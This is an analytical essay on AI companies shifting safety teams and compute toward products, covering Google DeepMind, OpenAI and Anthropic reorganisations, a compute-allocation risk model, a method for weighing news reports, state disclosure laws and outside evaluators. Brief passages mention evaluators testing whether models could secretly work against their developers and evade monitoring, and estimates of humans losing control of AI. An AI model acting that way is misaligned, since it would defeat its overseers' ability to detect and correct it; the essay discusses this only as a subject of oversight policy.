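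In April 2024 Google moved a different set of responsibility teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted these teams "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected the move to clarify who was responsible for what and to improve the exchange of information between users and the people working on models and products.

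In August 2026, about three weeks after Pichai and Hassabis announced DeepMind's change of leadership, Google decided to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from the lab to global affairs, the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after reviewing the internal email that announced the move, according to Drecksler (2026), *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that Woo also drew on internal message board discussions.

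The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users. Staff told managers that the move would reduce the team's independence and its knowledge of what the Gemini developers were building. According to Drecksler, some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions a worry that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

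Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This is a reasonable aim for a company with dozens of AI products, because scattered teams may apply different standards. But Google didn't address the complaint about access. In 2024 Pichai argued that responsibility teams work better near the people who build the models, and Google didn't say in its 2026 explanation why that was no longer true.

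The evidence for the transfer itself is strong, since it comes from an email and Google defended the decision. Nearly everything else published about it repeats Woo's report, sometimes less precisely. The Russian-language article *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes the group as 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including weapons threats. Readers could infer that all 90 test for weapons risks, but some of the team's work concerns the psychology of chatbot users.

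Nobody reported that Google had cut the team or changed what it studies. The staff's fears about access were predictions, made before the transfer took effect in September, but they were well informed because the staff knew which meetings, models and test results they relied on. A reporter could check the predictions by asking team members how long before release they now receive each model, and how long before release they received models in the summer of 2026.

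Independence is harder to judge, because the team was not fully independent inside DeepMind either. A lab that wants to release a model on time has a reason to play down a dangerous result, and so does a policy department, since the result could help a legislator who wants stricter rules. The transfer might therefore free the team from the people whose models it tests but make it answer to people who deal with governments. OpenAI's economists, who report to the company's head of global affairs, are in a similar position.

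Pichai's decision to move teams into DeepMind also didn't prevent a dispute over safety information. In August 2025, after the move, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the lab of breaking its safety commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they objected to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose safety report had come late. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The researchers may have finished their tests on time, in which case whoever approved the report caused the delay, and better access to the model would not have helped.

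### Andrea Vallone's assignment at OpenAI

Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on model policy, which deals with how a model should behave in difficult conversations. She left and joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times, whose story The Irish Times published, that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to a request for comment.

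Her assignment was safety research on a current product, and it existed because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. The Financial Times listed her among the people who left because OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over long-term research, but her reported complaint was that a task connected with ChatGPT was difficult. That doesn't show that OpenAI took her away from studying more distant dangers.

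The story doesn't explain why the mission was impossible. OpenAI may have given her too few people. Psychologists may not know how to help someone who prefers a chatbot to friends. Or OpenAI may have wanted to keep the features that created attachment, such as warmth and a memory of earlier conversations, because they brought users back. Revenue would have been the obstacle only in the last case. Vallone could say which explanation is right, and internal records of changes she proposed and OpenAI rejected could also show it.

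Mark Chen, replying for OpenAI in the same story, defended the amount of long-term research at the company and didn't mention her. The public evidence about her case is therefore limited to two unnamed sources and one quoted word, much less than there is about Leike's.

### Product engineers at Anthropic

Companies also move staff from products to preventing harm. In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If the number is right, this group was larger than Google's responsibility team. Critics of commercial AI companies say they want this kind of move.

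But few of the 150 would necessarily be doing safety research. Security engineers make it harder to steal a model or misuse the company's systems, which can prevent serious harm, but they mostly apply known methods. They also protect trade secrets. Reliability engineers keep the service running for paying customers, so a company concerned only with revenue would hire them too. Privacy work protects users and helps the company obey the law.

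The transfer is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up some product development, at least for a time. Counting it as a gain for safety would require knowing how many engineers went to each kind of work and whether they stayed there once the urgent problems were fixed. Without those details, adding 150 people to a count of Anthropic's safety researchers would be misleading.

### Which safety topics researchers publish on

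Individual cases can't show what companies study overall. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities, and sorted them into eight subjects. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, such as medicine and finance.

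The study's totals imply that safety made up about 15 percent of the companies' generative AI papers overall, compared with about 12 percent of the universities'. Company papers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while bias and other ethical problems, which show up when people use a product, had become almost entirely a university subject.

Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with a group of high-stakes topics that included persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, invented facts and copyright. They connect the companies' neglect of these topics with commercial incentives. Universities have no chatbot revenue to protect, so a better explanation for their low figure, which the study also gives, is that outsiders can't see how people use the products. Companies can see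 this, so incentives may still explain some of their neglect, but the gap of two percentage points is too small to show it.

The companies may also do more of this work than the count shows. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe tests of a model at its release, and these often cover persuasion and invented facts. They did not collect papers from Meta's own website either. The count would also miss any research on harm to users that a company kept secret.

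Strauss and colleagues found that safety researchers' papers are less and less about the faults of current products, the opposite of what we would expect if product pressure were pulling the researchers toward those faults. Their complaint that companies neglect the harm their products do now also conflicts with Leike's fear that OpenAI was neglecting the dangers of future models. Part of the conflict comes from the study's alignment category, which includes training chatbots to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This training happens before release, but it also makes the product easier to sell, so a paper on alignment may be commercial work.

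*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) is a larger count that covers the field as a whole. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose even faster, from about 35 to about 1,290.

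The safety papers were mostly technical. About 94 percent relied on automated measurements. Only 11 percent mentioned harm that affects society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva argues that the field's idea of safety leaves out harm to Black people in particular.

Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. Silva assigned each paper to a single class. Ethics covered discrimination and loss of privacy, while safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A study of a chatbot that gives worse medical advice to Black patients would normally have counted as ethics. The growth in safety papers is harder to explain this way, since the definitions were the same every year, but researchers may have begun to describe their work as safety research once the term became fashionable.

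Neither count shows that a reorganisation caused the pattern. Silva reports trends by conference and year, which combine company researchers with everyone else. Strauss and colleagues separate companies from universities, but the five companies reorganised at different times and in different directions, and the study doesn't compare any of them before and after a particular change. Its 383 company papers average about 15 per company per year. A drop from 15 safety papers to 11 in the year after a company broke up a team could easily be due to chance.

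A better test would compare one company's safety papers from several years before and after a reorganisation with papers from companies that had not reorganised their safety teams. For OpenAI, the dividing date could be May 2024, when the company disbanded its Superalignment team. The comparison could still mislead, because Leike and several colleagues took their research interests to other employers. A subject might disappear from OpenAI's papers and reappear in Anthropic's without any loss to the field.

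### Three uses for one stock of compute

Reports about OpenAI's compute usually compare research with products. The effect on safety also depends on which research loses chips. Gan's model divides a company's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so increasing one means reducing another.

The model covers an imagined period that begins when AI can do the programming for AI research and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts. Gan first assigns 50 percent of compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. If these shares stay the same, the period lasts 18 months.

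For a model of given ability, the pace of capability research varies with the amount of compute it receives, raised to the power 0.5:

pace ∝ (research share × total compute)^0.5

Halving the research share therefore slows research to about 71 percent of its former pace (the square root of one half), rather than 50 percent, because each extra chip contributes less than the one before. At that pace, the 18 months would stretch by 7.5 months if compute did not grow. With compute doubling every six months, the delay is only 4.1 months, because the slower company reaches the later stages when it has more chips.

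Safety research builds knowledge that reduces every later risk. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. For example, a company learns from the models its customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute. If that share falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, safety learning slows to 85 percent of its former speed (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.71).

In the model, danger comes from two sources. A capable AI system poses a risk every month it is in use, because it has repeated chances to do harm. Each gain in capability is also risky in itself, however long it takes. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion.

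These formulas let readers compare three ways to give customers more compute. Gan doesn't test allocations with less than 5 percent for safety, so the last two columns apply the formulas outside the tested range.

| | Starting shares | Half of capability research goes to customers | Half of safety research goes to customers | Half of both goes to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
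| Safety research | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Customers | 45% | 70% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Length of the period | 18 months | 22.1 months | 18 months | 22.1 months |
| Speed of safety learning | 100% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Monthly risk from having the final model in use | 100% | 70% | 125% | 93% |

If a company moves half of its capability research compute to serving customers and leaves safety research's compute unchanged, safety researchers have four more months to work before the most capable model arrives. The monthly risk from that model is 30 percent lower. Progress near the end is slower, so the company spends about 12 percent longer at each level of capability, but the lower monthly risk outweighs the longer exposure. Early in the period, researchers have had little extra time to learn, so the longer exposure raises the overall risk.

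Taking a tenth as much compute from safety research has the opposite effect. Capability arrives on the same dates, but safety researchers know less when it does, and the monthly risk from the final model rises by 25 percent. If a company halves both kinds of research, the monthly risk falls by 7 percent, but the exposure lasts longer, so the total risk by the end is slightly higher.

A newspaper could describe all three changes as "research loses compute to products". Epoch AI estimated that research and development took a falling share of OpenAI's compute, but its estimates can't show which change occurred because they don't separate safety research from capability research. Leike complained specifically about safety research, so in this model the change he described is more worrying than a much larger shift of compute from capability research to ChatGPT users would be.

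Gan also uses the model to ask whether a company that wants to do more safety research should take the chips from capability research or from customers. At the allocation the paper examines most closely, where safety already receives nearly 15 percent, an extra unit of safety compute reduces danger by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Taking it from capability research also delays better models, which leaves customers worse off. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mainly on how many of the chips customers could use once capability research had ended.

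The risk figures are assumptions. An example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI during the period if nothing changes, and a 40 percent chance under rules that require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. Gan uses the 75 percent figure and also tries 25 percent. Gan treats the drop from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the strength of safety research to match. Gan also assumes the starting shares of compute. The percentages in the table's last row depend on the assumed strength of safety research, so they illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of the danger at OpenAI or anywhere else.

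Some of the model's simplifications favour moving chips to customers. In the model, serving more people adds no danger, although an AI system with more users has more chances to cause harm. The model also has only one company and represents its rivals as a limit on delay. If OpenAI slowed its capability research and a less careful competitor took the lead, the extra months might not make anyone safer. Gan also notes that safety research can advance capability and that outsiders find the two hard to tell apart, so a real company could not always tell which column of the table applied to it.

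### Product feedback and unwelcome findings

In his reply to the Financial Times, Mark Chen said that combining research with real-world use "strengthens our science" by speeding up feedback and making the work more rigorous. This is plausible for safety research. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model's answers vary with the user's wording and the software around it, so a laboratory test can miss faults that appear in ordinary use. Only the companies hold the records of conversations and safety incidents that would reveal these faults. For example, it would have been hard for Vallone to study attachment to ChatGPT without ChatGPT's users.

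Strauss and colleagues think the companies with the best information have the strongest reasons to play down what it shows. A finding that a product harms people can reduce sales, help people suing the company, or lead to new regulation. They cite lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers. A researcher who expects managers to block publication of such a finding may choose another subject, leaving no suppressed paper for a reporter to find.

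The best-known dispute over an unwelcome paper took place at Google in December 2020. Fortune (2021) reports that executives told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper or remove its Google authors' names. The paper discussed the risks of large language models, which Google was developing. Gebru said Google fired her by email, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Both sides agree that executives objected to the paper, so the case is good evidence that a company will intervene against research on its own technology, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

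More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is thinner. Researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held back work that made its models look bad. In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers asked to be released from confidentiality agreements so they could discuss the risks of AI in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Their request suggests that the agreements prevent them from saying something they want to say, although confidentiality agreements also cover plenty of information unrelated to safety.

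The two arguments are compatible, because product data affects what researchers can discover and revenue affects what the company does about it. Which matters more probably depends on who suffers from the fault. If a coding assistant deletes customers' files, those customers will complain or leave, so the company earns more by finding the cause and fixing it. If a chatbot makes lonely people spend more time talking to it, the harmful behaviour may increase revenue, particularly when the company sells advertising. Researchers in a product team would have excellent data on both problems, but a much better chance of getting the file deletion fixed.

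Customers and product data help little in studying a danger that current models are too weak to show. The Superalignment team worked on systems that did not yet exist, so users could not report faults in them, and improvements to ChatGPT did not depend on the team's results. The case for product feedback is weakest for this kind of research, which a company under commercial pressure can postpone for years without losing customers.

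## How to weigh a new report, and what disclosure could settle

A reader of a new report about redirected research usually has an article, a company's reply and perhaps an hour. That is seldom enough to find out whether the report is true, but it is enough to work out which parts deserve belief. The steps below need only public material. Their order matters because a reader has to decide what a claim is before counting the sources for it.

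### Six steps

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has moved a third of its AI lab to advertising.

1. State which of the five claims the report makes, with a number, a date and a destination. This one concerns people. In a lab of 90, it means that about 30 researchers who worked there in January were working for the advertising business by, say, June. If the article also mentions chips or a new boss, it makes several claims, and each needs its own verdict.
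2. Trace the story to its first source. Follow the attributions back to a reporter who spoke to someone or saw a document, and ignore articles that only cite that reporter.
3. List the independent evidence of each kind: insiders, memos, named accounts, filings, and papers or job records. An employee who leaks a memo to one newspaper and describes it to another is still one source. Missing evidence counts against the report only if it would probably have appeared had the report been true. A company doesn't file a layoff notice when it transfers people, so the lack of a notice means nothing. It would mean more if, a year later, none of the lab's researchers listed an advertising job on a professional profile.
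4. Compare the denial with the claim, part by part. "We remain committed to fundamental research" leaves the number, the date and the destination untouched. "Nobody has moved from the lab to advertising this year" contradicts the whole claim, and one counterexample would prove it false. If a spokesperson disputes only the number, the rest of the claim becomes more believable.
5. Write down rival explanations and what each would lead us to expect. The advertising business may have hired 30 scientists from outside, in which case the lab's own researchers would still be there. Or the company may have renamed a group that already worked on recommendations, in which case its members' older papers would be on that subject.
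6. Name a later observation that would change the verdict, and set a date for it. It is best to do this before looking for more evidence, because almost anything can seem to fit the report afterwards. If the lab publishes fewer papers, people will say its researchers have left, and if it publishes more, they will say it is clearing a backlog.

### Combining the evidence

Some simple arithmetic shows how far each piece of evidence should move a reader's opinion. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 33 percent chance is odds of about 0.5. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its ratio:

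new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

The starting probability for the invented report is 33 percent, the proportion of takeover rumours that led to a bid. This is a placeholder, because nobody knows the right figure for reports about research. The ratios that follow are also illustrative.

Three other outlets now repeat the story. If they only rewrote the first article, they would have published the same words whether or not it was true, so their ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 33 percent. If one of them had found its own witness, with a ratio of 3, the odds would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, or 60 percent. A reader who treats all three as independent witnesses multiplies 0.5 by 3 three times and reaches odds of 13.5, or 93 percent.

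Next, a second newsroom sees a memo ordering the transfer. Say this would happen in 30 percent of cases where a company had moved the researchers and in 5 percent of cases where it hadn't, which gives a ratio of 6. The company then issues a specific denial. If it would do so in 35 percent of cases where the report is true and 50 percent of cases where it is false, the ratio is 0.7. The odds become 0.5 × 6 × 0.7 = 2.1, which is a probability of about 68 percent.

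Each row of the table changes one of these assumptions and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.1 | 68% |
| Start at 10 percent instead of 33 | 0.47 | 32% |
| Start at 50 percent | 4.2 | 81% |
| Memo mentions only "closer work" with advertising (ratio 1.5) | 0.53 | 34% |
| Memo names the researchers and their new managers (ratio 15) | 5.25 | 84% |
| Company would deny a true report as readily as a false one (ratio 1) | 3 | 75% |
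| Company almost never denies a true report (ratio 0.2) | 0.6 | 38% |

The answers range from 32 to 84 percent, so quoting 68 percent as if someone had measured it would be misleading. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing mistakes. Treating three copies as three witnesses multiplied the odds by 27, far more than the memo did. The memo's wording also matters more than its existence, since a vague memo would barely change the estimate.

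The method assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. If the newspaper's original source also leaked the memo, the memo is still evidence, but its ratio should be lower than 6.

The observation named in the last step can outweigh everything before it. Suppose a year later the reader looks up 60 researchers who used to publish from the lab and finds only two in advertising. If that result is ten times as probable when the report is false as when it is true, the odds that the report is true fall from 2.1 to 0.21, a probability of about 17 percent. Finding 20 in advertising would instead nearly confirm the report.

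### The February 2026 report on OpenAI

The Financial Times report that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT combines several of the five claims. Its reporters spoke to the insiders directly, so it is the original source, and the copy in The Irish Times adds no evidence.

In the story, a former senior employee said that in theory there was "some willingness to do other kinds of research", but that getting resources for it was very difficult. By that account, OpenAI had changed who got the chips without forbidding any subject, so the claim is more about compute than about official goals.

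Altman also declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released a model that scored better than OpenAI's on independent tests. A few months of emergency work could explain the refused requests as well as a lasting change of priorities could. But it wouldn't explain everything in the story, because one person said that OpenAI had been winding down other projects for a year. A log of requests from before and after the "code red" would show whether refusals rose with it.

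In his denial, Mark Chen said OpenAI was confident in its research roadmap "towards an automated researcher", which suggests what he counts as long-term research. OpenAI would presumably build such a system from language models, so much of the foundational research he was defending may be the same work that the insiders said was crowding out theirs.

In the table, "supported" means there is good evidence for the specific claim and the company's reply doesn't contradict it. "Contested" means relevant evidence conflicts with a relevant denial. "Unknown" means the evidence is too vague to judge, not that the claim is probably false.

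| Claim | Evidence and reply | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moved researchers to product teams | Insiders described reorganised teams but gave no names or numbers | Unknown | Staff lists from early 2025 and early 2026 |
| OpenAI moved compute away from research | Several people described refused or inadequate grants outside language models; Chen said foundational research still took most compute | Contested | Requests and grants by team, before and after December 2025 |
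| OpenAI changed its research goals | Ten current and former employees described a shift to language models; Chen cited hundreds of long-term projects | Supported for a concentration on language models; contested for a turn from research to products | Lists of approved projects and the reasons for approving them |
| OpenAI restricted publication | The story described no rule; it mentioned only Tom Cunningham's complaint about economic research, and OpenAI has denied suppressing any | Unknown | A written rule, with finished papers that it held back |
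| OpenAI put research under product executives | Insiders described a structure built around ChatGPT but not who reported to whom | Unknown | Organisation charts from the same two dates |

The compute estimates for 2025 don't settle the second row, because they don't separate language models from other research. The robotics reorganisation of November 2026 doesn't settle the last row either, because it came nine months later and moved the researchers into Chen's own organisation. None of the five verdicts concerns advertising, which the insiders didn't mention.

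### State disclosure laws

Almost everything in the table's last column is a company record, so a law could in principle make OpenAI produce it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require disclosures from developers of the most capable models. All three laws place their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. None requires a company to report how it divides its staff or compute.

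California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, requires a large developer to publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The company must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. A company could move half its lab to advertising and still meet all these duties.

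The law does forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a company follows its framework. That probably wouldn't cover Chen's statement about compute, because he was talking about research in general.

A promise about safety research could be different. If OpenAI had written its 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute into a framework under SB 53, it would have had to comply with the pledge, or publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of dropping it. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to include such numbers, and these obligations give companies a reason to leave them out.

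According to the California Governor's Office (2025), SB 53 also creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If California builds it, outside researchers might be able to use its chips to study questions that companies have dropped, but they would still have to find out which questions those were.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law on frameworks and model reports. It also requires companies to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

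The act allows that office to consider further reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. Of the three laws, this one offers the best chance of a reporting rule on compute. Because the office would have to connect its questions to safety, it could more easily justify asking what share of compute goes to safety research than how many scientists now work on advertisements.

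### Audits in Illinois

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits of what companies disclose, starting in 2030. The final law doesn't require them, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York doesn't either.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets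 first.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on frameworks, reports and statements, which don't cover how many researchers changed teams or how many chips they had. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority, and this assessment could expose some effects of a reorganisation on safety work. For example, if a company's framework gave a team like Google's responsibility team the job of testing models before release, an auditor could ask whether the team still received models in time to test them after a reorganisation.

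A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes, so the penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company of that size. A critical report that customers and investors can read may be a stronger deterrent.

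### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can see things that published frameworks leave out. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. No law requires this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators can see and publish.

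Anthropic has given the most access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction.

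The forbidden subjects Reuters lists don't include how Anthropic divides its staff and compute. Six people working inside the company would probably notice if a safety team lost half its chips, and they could describe this as one of Anthropic's practices. They would have less reason to study whether a scientist had moved from open-ended research to a paid product. If they included a figure for compute, Anthropic might call it a trade secret, and readers would learn only that the figure existed.

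Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two firms already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

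OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. They will see training data, unreleased models and monitoring systems, but their questions concern how models behave, not how OpenAI allocates researchers or chips.

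If anyone did ask about allocation, one of Apollo's terms would restrict what it could publish. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that executives had refused her requests for compute, Apollo would need the records of those requests or OpenAI's confirmation to publish her account. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would still learn more than they would from an ordinary "no comment", because they would know that evaluators had raised a specific matter with the company.

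Public ratings such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index compare AI companies, but they are based on less access than evaluators have and depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. A rating can reward a company for publishing how it divides staff and compute, which gives competitors a reason to do the same, but it can't reveal a division that the company keeps secret. A low transparency score is also poor evidence that a company has redirected its research, because a company may hide a growing research programme as carefully as a shrinking one.

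### Minimum shares of compute

A government that set minimum shares of compute for particular uses would have to measure them. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan uses, suggests such a rule in *How to pace the US frontier*. American companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The rule is meant to slow the development of dangerous AI while letting companies keep earning money. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can do all of a company's programming. Its members' median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030.

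Such a rule would force companies to do much of what critics now accuse them of. Paying and free users accounted for at most 34 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026. If spending is a fair guide to chip use, the company would have to at least double that share. But safety research would also rise about sixfold, from roughly 4 percent of its compute to 25 percent, so a headline about research losing chips to products would leave out the purpose of the change.

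Inspectors could check the customers' share most easily, but a company could still cheat. Cloud providers can tell whether chips are training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites. But a company runs its models to produce artificial training data as well as to serve customers, and it could pay an outside firm to pose as a customer, generate the data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. It would also place auditors inside the companies to check that the customers are real.

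The safety share is harder to check. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. A company also knows far more than a regulator about what each experiment is for, so it could label almost anything as safety research.

The proposal avoids the problem by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with every competitor. The prospect of helping rivals usually discourages open-ended research, but here it would discourage companies from using safety compute for anything other than safety.

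Publication might also lead a company to keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments for fear of revealing them, so the published research would concern less relevant systems. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, letting auditors approve exceptions, and raising it toward 25 percent if the work improves safety without advancing capability too much. Alternatively, companies could keep the research private, and auditors would estimate how much it had improved the companies' models.

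Gan's model offers some support for fixed shares. In it, a regulator who commits to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works loses little, as long as that research doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the regulator can misjudge how large the loss will be, so telling the two kinds of research apart matters even after a government has chosen the percentages. The AI Futures Project raises a different objection to its own proposal, that constant shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the time is less valuable.

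Even perfect enforcement would leave most reports of redirection unsettled. Auditors would know how much compute went to customers, to published safety research and to everything else, but the last category would still combine the training of commercial models with open-ended research. Auditors also couldn't tell from these shares where researchers worked.

Companies can disclose more voluntarily. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that they publish information about how far AI is automating their research. The AI Futures Project suggests they try telling the public or an outside assessor how they divide their compute. It doubts any company will do so alone, because the disclosure would help its competitors.
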